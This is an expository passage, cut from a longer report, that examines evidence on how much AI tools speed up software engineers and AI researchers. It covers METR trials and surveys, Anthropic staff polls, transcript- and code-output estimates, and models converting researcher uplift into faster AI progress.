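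Consistent answers can still be wrong. The developers in the first trial believed both before and after it that AI saved them a fifth to a quarter of their time, and they were wrong both times. The only survey figure that can be compared with a trial is the 1.3 for March 2025. It is close to the 1.32 that those developers forecast in early 2025, which turned out to be wrong, at least for them.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. That is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers receive most of the value of what their employees produce, so an employee's willingness to pay may have little to do with productivity. METR suggests repeating the question with real stakes, so that some respondents would lose access for a month.

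METR's employees reported lower value uplift than any other group. They know about the earlier trial, so they may have lowered their answers, either making them more accurate or overcorrecting. AI may also help less with their work, or they may be less free to switch to tasks that suit it. METR leans slightly towards thinking its employees' answers are more accurate, which would mean that most other respondents overestimated their gains.

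METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubts the agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

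METR therefore could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. An average of 12, like the one from Anthropic's staff in October, would put the typical employee among these extreme cases, although the staff had newer models by then.

### Correcting for misjudged time

Surveys have tended to produce larger gains than experiments. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may account for part of the difference. The early 2025 trial is the only one that directly shows participants misjudging their own speedup. They believed they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but the measured figure was 0.84.

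A forecaster might try to correct later surveys for the same error. The believed factor was 1.49 times the measured one, so the forecaster could divide every reported factor by 1.49. The developers underestimated their time with AI by 39% of the time the work took without it, so the forecaster could instead express each reported time with AI as a percentage of the time without it and add 39 percentage points.

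| Reported factor | Implied time with AI, as a share of time without it | Factor after dividing by 1.49 | Factor after adding 39 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8% | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Both corrections reproduce the result of the trial they come from, but for a reported factor of 12 they differ almost fourfold. Adding 39 points can never give a factor above 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.6, so it cannot be right if large gains are possible. Dividing by 1.49 assumes that people who now work with agents all day overstate their gains by the same proportion as 16 developers did in early 2025. There is little reason to trust either correction under conditions very different from the trial's.

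Small errors in estimating the time saved also matter more when the factor is high. A factor of 4 means AI saves 75% of the time, and a factor of 12 means it saves 92%. That difference of 17 percentage points is less than half the error the developers made.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of staff about Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in February 2026. According to the model's system card, they estimated productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (a factor of 2) and a mean of 152%. With only 16 answers, one answer of 700% contributes 44 percentage points to the mean.

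The factor of about 4 for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic describes it as the gain in output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. That should exclude some Cadillac tasks, but people may still have counted extra charts and tools they made as part of a familiar project.

Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and that METR had found developers overestimating their gains. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had at first published the figure without giving the question or indicating how long people had spent answering it. Greenblatt had the impression that well-informed employees who had thought about it in some detail would put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. He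 would like an outside organisation to run such surveys in the same way at every AI company.

METR's survey, taken at about the same time, found a median self-reported speedup of 3x. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the public did, so their answer of 4x is about what one would expect if they judged their own work the way METR's respondents did. Their estimate may contain the same errors.

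The people Anthropic asked and the way it asked them both changed, so the rise from 2 to 4 to October's informal 12 in less than a year is weak evidence of a steep trend. If the same people had answered the same question each time, and always exaggerated by half, the exaggeration would cancel out when comparing dates. METR wants to repeat its own survey with the same participants, which would also show whether the uplift they report in March 2027 matches the 2.5 they forecast.

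METR has since examined Anthropic's staff surveys as part of an 11-week investigation of the company's pace of progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

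### METR's criticisms and advice

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey of 16 people in detail. Most of the criticism concerns a different question in the survey, about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it concluded that the model was not close to automating research.

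The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. The follow-up singled out people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it was far more likely to lower the result than to raise it. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

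METR also thought the survey's framing could encourage people to understate what the model could do. Staff could see from the opening line that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher risk level in its safety policy. The table containing the key question had a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

These flaws would all make AI look less capable than it is. Answers about productivity probably err in the other direction, because people overestimate how much time AI saves them. So the same 16 people may have underestimated how close AI was to replacing a researcher and overestimated how much it helped researchers. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

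METR advises companies that ask the replacement question to let staff answer with any percentage, or at least to offer an option below 1%. It also recommends wording the question neutrally, surveying more people, and reporting what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

In productivity surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It expects managers and productivity researchers to give less biased answers than the people who do the work, but it has not yet tested this. Managers at an AI company may also have their own reasons to think well of the company's products. METR advises keeping surveys short, since many participants in its own survey complained of fatigue.

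### What each method can identify

A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect on how long particular people take to do particular tasks. A survey can cover almost any quantity, including value, but it measures only what people believe.

| Method | What it identifies | Likely error as an estimate of value uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of early 2025 | Effect on time in large, familiar projects | Too low for new or unfamiliar code |
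| Follow-up of late 2025 | Effect on time for tasks that people were willing to do without AI | Too low |
| Survey question about speed | Perceived time saved, usually on current tasks | Too high |
| Survey question about value | Perceived value uplift | Probably too high |

METR thinks the tasks in the trials plausibly fall somewhere between old and new tasks, because the developers chose what to submit when they already had AI but might have to work without it. This hardly matters in the first trial, where people did not seem to have changed which tasks they did in response to AI, but some had done so by the time of the follow-up.

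The trial and the survey err in opposite directions, so a forecaster can still use them to set rough limits. For skilled programmers in late 2025 and early 2026, the follow-up suggests a value uplift of more than about 1.04 to 1.22, and the survey suggests one of less than about 2. These limits assume that the trial and survey participants were alike, and they ignore the trial's statistical uncertainty, with intervals that extend below 1. Anthropic's figures of 2, 4 and 12 all come from surveys, so they can at best serve as upper limits for its staff.

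Even if every employee answered accurately, a survey would not measure the company's serial labour acceleration, because employees may not know where their work gets held up or what AI agents contribute elsewhere in the company. METR regards even a perfect measure of each person's value uplift as only a proxy for AI's effect on AI progress.

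## Inferring the gain from agent transcripts and code output

Using records of work avoids asking people to remember what they did, as surveys do, or to give up AI for half of their tasks, as trials do. Coding agents save a transcript of each session, with the person's requests, the agent's actions and the resulting changes to the code. Companies also know how long their agents run, how much they cost and how much code each engineer adds. But the records only cover what people did with AI, so someone still has to estimate what the same work would have taken without it.

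### Judging time from transcripts

METR's Amy Deng gave this job to a language model. She collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026, and calculated for each person and each day

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

To estimate the time spent working with AI, Deng split the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once even if the person was using several sessions, which avoids the double counting that was a problem in METR's second trial. But the method can miss reading time. If someone reads an agent's work for half an hour before replying, the method may count only ten minutes, which makes AI look faster than it is.

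Estimating the time without AI took two steps. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent had done, but kept the code changes. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then read the shortened transcript, worked out which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful results.

Deng told the judge to ignore requests the person rejected or abandoned, and work that exists only because of AI, such as setting up agents or fixing silly bugs the agent introduced. The time people spent on failed requests still counts as time with AI, so failures lower the factor.

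To check the judge, Deng compared its time estimates with 34 made by METR staff, mostly about their own sessions. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the judge's estimates separated long tasks from short ones well. But they were longer than the human estimates in most cases.

The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. With errors of this size, Deng thinks the method can distinguish a factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100, but the individual figures are only approximate.

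### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Deng believes that the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One reason is that the sessions include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and said that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. These made up 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. Suppose this person's factor was 4. If the extra work was worth nothing, the factor would fall to 53% of 4, or about 2.1.

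The judge also overestimates how long the work would have taken by hand. It counts a request as successful if the person left without complaining. It processes each session separately, so it can count the same work twice when someone starts again after a failure. And METR's staff would finish faster than the generic engineer its estimates are based on, because they mostly do work they specialise in.

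Deng asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made their work that day, and everyone gave a lower figure than the judge's estimate for that person. People tend to overestimate their own speedup, so the judge's even higher estimates are probably well above the true speedup.

Finally, people do not spend the whole day with Claude Code. If someone gets a factor of 4 during four hours of coding and then has four hours of meetings, the day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, for an overall factor of 2.5. Deng calls the bound soft because AI might help someone even more with work outside Claude Code, although she doubts this was true of these seven people.

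The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Across the group, people who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Developers in METR's first trial worked on one task at a time, so the trial could have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But the tasks people add because an agent is available may be the ones that matter least.

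### The same method on public code

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had no transcripts, so it used 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged (accepted into the shared code) between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models from different companies read a description of each pull request and a sample of the changed code, and each estimated how many hours an engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread the hours evenly over the days on which the author saved changes for that pull request.

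The table shows the results for 41 core contributors. A contributor-day is one person's work on one day. The first and last quarters are incomplete.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours of work or more | 24 hours of work or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
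| 2026, second | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% in the first row represents only two days, so the end of 2025 is a more reliable baseline. The share of days with more work than anyone could do by hand in 24 hours has risen about eightfold since then.

Hours of output alone do not give an uplift figure, because nobody recorded how long the contributors worked. If they all worked eight hours a day on this code, 12 hours of output would be a factor of 1.5 and 24 hours a factor of 3. On that assumption, 75% of the days in the latest quarter fall below 1.5. If the contributors also did other work on those days, the factor would be higher. But someone who worked on a change for three days and saved it only on the third would appear to have done it all in one day, which would make that day's factor too high.

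The three models ranked the pull requests by size very similarly, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the upward trend is more reliable than the estimated hours. Deng's check against human estimates does not validate these estimates, because her judge's input was whole sessions, while these models' input was mostly the finished code. Like Deng, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound.

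### Agent running time and spending

Companies can also count the hours their agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked.

Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this comes to 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday and does not mean that researchers are 3.1 times as productive. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or it might spend a night monitoring a training run. OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the uses that have grown notably this year. Running time can even fall as AI improves, because a new model that does the same work in half the time runs for half as many hours.

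To turn running time into labour, a forecaster would need to know how many hours of human work an agent-hour is worth. Call this number w. If people get as much done themselves as they did before, then

total labour ÷ human labour = 1 + 3.1 × w

This gives 1.3 if w is 0.1, 4.1 if w is 1, and 10.3 if w is 3. No published measurement shows which of these is closest. The formula also overstates the gain from AI because it leaves out the time people lose from their own work when they supervise agents. Since it counts agents as extra staff, the result is closer to a parallel factor than a serial one.

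*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. More agent-hours may therefore add little if nobody has time to instruct the agents or look at their output. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

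Spending has similar problems. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Because use is so uneven, the average of 3.1 agent-workdays may reflect a few heavy users more than the typical researcher. Spending would be better evidence of value if it came out of a budget that researchers could spend on something else.

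OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter, and the number was higher in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than running time, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Eight times as much code

Forecasters have analysed code output more closely than any other activity count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per person as they used to. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code.

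Anthropic compares current output per engineer with 2021–2025 in its introduction and with 2024 in a later passage. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the two baselines differ only because the first includes 2025, when output was already rising. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.1 times that level, and eight times that average would be 8.8 times the output of 2024.

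The company also attributes the increase to the "typical engineer", but the figure is a mean. It is all merged code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

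### From code to research

Kwa asks what the eightfold increase implies about the output of a researcher. He starts with these assumptions:

- Before AI, researchers spent half their time coding.
- AI does not speed up anything except coding.
- A line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, with code and other work in place of labour and compute:

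research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Like METR's engineer with documents and pull requests, researchers do best to keep spending half their time on code, so they do the same amount of other work as before. Code has risen by a factor of 8 and other work by a factor of 1, so

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 = 2.83

This is a value uplift, so it can exceed the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when coding takes half the week. Uplift is 1.78 on old tasks and 4.5 on new ones.

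If researchers spent a share β of their time on code before AI, and code output has risen by a factor M, the rule becomes

uplift = M^β

Kwa uses a β of 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable. The uplift estimate depends heavily on β. With M at 8, the uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be 2.

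Kwa presents the result as serial labour acceleration, but the model describes one researcher and leaves out time lost waiting for colleagues, so the figure for a whole company could be lower.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Code and other work may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes. In the general CES case, let σ be the elasticity of substitution between them and g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Then

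uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ−1)

At σ = 1 the first formula breaks down, and the Cobb-Douglas rule takes its place. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8. For any assumed σ, the two equations can be solved for g and the uplift. These are three rows of Kwa's table, with β at 0.5:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
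|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects nearly cancel out. When the elasticity is low, extra code is worth little without more of everything else, so sensible researchers spend less time coding. If they still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made them extremely fast at it, which frees up a lot of time for other work. When the elasticity is high, the extra code is worth more, but researchers have taken time away from other work to produce it.

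How well the effects cancel depends on M. For values of σ near 1, a small change in σ alters the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

β × (1 − β) × (−ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2) × change in σ

The third factor is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's value of 8 happens to be close to this, so at 8, raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%.

This is also why Kwa prefers code output to coding speed as evidence. If a forecaster knew only that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the same model would give an uplift between 2.2 and 4.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

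The coincidence will not last if output keeps growing. At 20 times the old output, the uplift would be 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 with an elasticity of 2. Kwa extended the recent trend and estimated that output had passed 10 times the old level by the end of June 2026.

The eightfold rise in code output is also evidence about the elasticity between code and other work. If that elasticity were zero, code would be useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. Even infinitely fast coding would free only the half of the week that coding used to take, so other work could at most double, and there would be no reason to produce more than twice as much code. Kwa finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. This bound does not apply to the elasticity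 between labour and compute.

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code in which a mistake would ruin a large experiment. In a second model, Kwa therefore separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that AI helps much less with high-stakes code. If half of the coding time before AI went to each, AI would make writing low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Much of the eightfold increase would then be low-stakes code, and the uplift would fall to 2.49. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

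His central estimate is about 2.5. He thinks it could be higher because AI probably helps with other work too. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Verbose code

The first problem with these estimates is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become more verbose by that factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times (8 ÷ 1.83). The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

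Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He argues that AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and that newer models do not seem much more verbose. If so, most of the later growth is real. But he also says verbosity could keep rising, because people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and unread code can become bloated.

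In an online discussion of the estimate, one reader guessed that AI writes 25–66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps 50–100% more counting unnecessary tests and instruction files for agents. Another participant thought AI could be inflating line counts by a factor of anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. Under the simple square-root rule, that range gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.5. To narrow the range, the same participant suggested giving an AI large samples of human and AI code and having it delete as many lines as possible from both without changing what the code does.

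### Code of little value

Some of the new code does new things that were not much needed. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

Kwa replies that the model already allows for some of this. In a CES function, each additional line is worth less than the last, especially when the elasticity is low. A further correction is justified only if people write more of this code than the model predicts. He accepts that they might, and that code written more than 20 times as fast could be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code.

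Code can also be valuable to Anthropic without contributing to research. One participant in the discussion suspected that most of the new code belongs to products such as Claude Code. That code can help attract customers, but it doesn't directly make the next model better. Kwa's calculation applies to researchers, while the eightfold figure covers everyone who contributes code. He says the uplift in research would be lower if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research, though he does not expect changes in who counts as a contributor to matter much.

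Another participant, who uses agents to build software, reported that coding was no longer the bottleneck. The team could test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, more code will mostly mean more tests of mediocre ideas.

### Time not spent to maximise research

The narrow range in Kwa's table depends on the assumption that researchers divide their time well, which Kwa calls somewhat dubious. People may code more because it has become fun or convenient, or because the company encourages it. The developers in METR's first trial used AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa attributes that partly to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff do not share, but he still finds it believable that the staff spend more time on code than they should. He thinks the problem probably grows as uplift rises.

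Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well, and infers that code must be a reasonably good substitute for other work. A participant in the discussion pointed out that someone who is sure code is a poor substitute could instead infer that researchers are using their time badly. Code output is also easy to measure, so people may feel rewarded for producing it even without a formal incentive.

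The assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, but researchers carry on coding for half the week out of habit. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work as before. The CES function gives

uplift = (0.5 × 8^(−1) + 0.5 × 1^(−1))^(−1) = 1.78

where Kwa's table has 2.75 for the same elasticity and the same increase in code. With an elasticity of 2, the same habit would give 3.66 instead of 2.91. The range of 2.75 to 2.91 becomes 1.78 to 3.66, so the estimate is robust to the elasticity only if people respond sensibly to it.

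Anthropic could test part of this by measuring how much time its researchers spend coding. If they still spend half the week on it, either the elasticity is close to 1 or they have not adjusted. Asking them to rank what they would do with an extra day might help show which.

### Disagreement within METR

Kwa published the estimate as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study of the first trial, agrees that a single researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2, but he thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5 times than 8, "and then the argument falls apart". He also worries more than Kwa about which people the figure covers.

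The square-root rule gives 1.58 for Rush's 2.5, close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic a few months earlier. If correcting for verbosity and useless code cuts the eightfold figure by more than half, the uplift from coding falls below 2. Kwa thinks the uplift would be below 2 only if these effects were very large and AI helped little with other work. Even with Rush's 2.5, for example, the total uplift would be 2 if AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.6 times as fast.

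## Converting faster researchers into faster AI progress

Even if Kwa is right that Anthropic's researchers get about 2.5 times as much done with AI, the company's models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiment compute is limited and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs.

### From labour to overall progress

In the essay on the figure of 4, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt makes the conversion in two steps. The first uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

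algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, and each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI. For the second step, Greenblatt estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so

overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

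If the labour factor is 4 and experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76 times as fast. Greenblatt rounds these to 2.15 and 1.75.

Other labour figures go through the same steps, if a forecaster is willing to take each one as a true serial labour acceleration:

| Labour factor | Origin | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
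|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's best guess, April 2026 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, mid-2026 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 3.92 | 2.95 |

If researchers work 12 times faster, labour and compute have equal weights, and software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson estimates, then overall progress is only 2.2 times faster. Fairly small changes in the weights change this result by a third.

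To find the labour factor that doubles overall progress, start from the end. Training compute still contributes 1/3, so algorithms have to contribute 5/3. That requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, and

labour = 2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold in either input. He is also unsure of the exponents, and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour.

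| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress at a labour factor of 4 | Overall progress at a labour factor of 4 | Labour factor that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 1.74 | 1.49 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

The exponent matters much more for some questions than for others. Depending on the exponent, a labour factor of 4 multiplies overall progress by between 1.3 and 2.1, while doubling progress requires a labour factor between 3.7 and 21.

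### Checking the weights

Company budgets offer a rough check on the exponent. If a company spends its research money well, the last dollar spent on staff speeds up research as much as the last dollar spent on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent on each input then equals its share of the budget. It cites a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, overall progress would double only at a labour factor of 2.5^3 ≈ 16.

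That exponent is probably too low for this purpose. The cost of training a model includes its final training run, so salaries should make up more than a third of the budget for research alone. Budgets also reflect the value of hiring more people to work in parallel, rather than the value of making each person faster. If multiplying the staff by N is worth a speedup of N^0.7, as Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment suggests for moderate growth, an exponent of 0.33 on headcount corresponds to 0.33 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.48 on speed, which is fairly close to Greenblatt's 0.55.

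The share of progress that comes from algorithms is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with training compute:

share from algorithms = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ [ln(yearly growth in efficiency) + ln(yearly growth in training compute)]

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency range from threefold growth a year, for the initial stage of training alone, to tenfold for the whole process. With training compute growing 4.5-fold and Greenblatt's exponents, these estimates give:

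| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from algorithms | Labour factor that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 42% | 9.1 |
| 3.5-fold | 45% | 8.3 |
| 10-fold | 60% | 5.9 |

None of them reaches two thirds. But if training compute now grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, tenfold growth in efficiency gives a share of 66%. Greenblatt's share is therefore reasonable for someone who accepts the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and expects training compute to grow more slowly than it used to.

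According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may also come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, some of what these estimates count as algorithmic progress required more training compute, and faster researchers alone could not speed it up.

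### How much labour would double progress

Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents but puts the labour factor needed for a doubling at about 3.5, because he stops after the first step. He asks when research and development would go twice as fast, and 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. At that point overall progress would be only 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.67 times as fast, because training compute would still be growing at its old rate. Likewise, his estimate of 2.83 from code output gives a speedup of 1.77 times for algorithmic progress and 1.51 times overall.

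Both calculations are correct, but they suit different purposes. Kwa compares his 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy defines that threshold as a doubling of overall capabilities progress, so the calculation has to include training compute, and 5.3 is the better figure for this comparison.

Greenblatt understands the equivalent figure to be about 8 in the model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability. He describes his own model as a simplified version of theirs with somewhat different constants. Reducing the share from algorithms to a half, with nothing else changed, raises his figure from 5.3 to 7.4, which closes most of the gap.

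Anthropic's figure is much higher. It wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was the 4x reported in the survey, the required uplift would be about 40x.

Greenblatt is very sceptical that doubling the speed of overall AI progress would take a serial labour acceleration of 40. His formula gives 5.4 times faster overall progress at that level, although 40 is outside the range in which he trusts it. He suspects that Anthropic has its own model of AI progress, which reaches less worrying conclusions than the public ones, and thinks the company should publish it or let outsiders review it. He also suggests a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic was talking about survey answers. Staff might say "40" by the time overall progress had doubled in speed, whatever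 their true acceleration was.

If the true serial labour acceleration was 1.55 when staff reported 4, ten times the true value is 15.5. An acceleration of 15.5 would more than double the pace of overall progress if the exponent on labour is one third, which is within Greenblatt's plausible range.

| Source | What doubles | Labour factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Algorithmic progress | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | Overall progress | 5.3 |
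| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | Overall progress | About 8 |
| Anthropic's system card | Overall progress | About 40, if it meant ten times the survey's 4 |

### If compute limits what labour can do

A true serial factor of 40 is also possible if labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute. Greenblatt thinks research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a low elasticity. Keeping his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but changing the elasticity of substitution gives:

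| Elasticity between labour and compute | Overall progress at a labour factor of 4 | Overall progress at a labour factor of 40 | Labour factor that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.97 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.76 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.8 | None |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | None |

Anthropic's figure of 40 would be exactly right if the elasticity were about 0.55. If the elasticity is 0.5, labour alone can never make algorithmic progress more than 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast, so overall progress can't double however fast the researchers become.

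Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and a week-long run takes a week even if the researcher thinks ten times as fast.

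The opposing argument is that faster researchers also get more out of each run. Both sides accept that this helps, but they disagree about whether it keeps helping once researchers have made the obvious improvements and labour has grown tenfold or more while compute hasn't.

Some forecasting models avoid the issue by making an extreme assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the model. Under that assumption, no amount of labour uplift affects progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could limit progress but leaves it out of the model, so the results cannot reflect this bottleneck.

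### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of this elasticity at leading AI companies. They used the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and a company that can't should hardly change the ratio. The elasticity is the slope in

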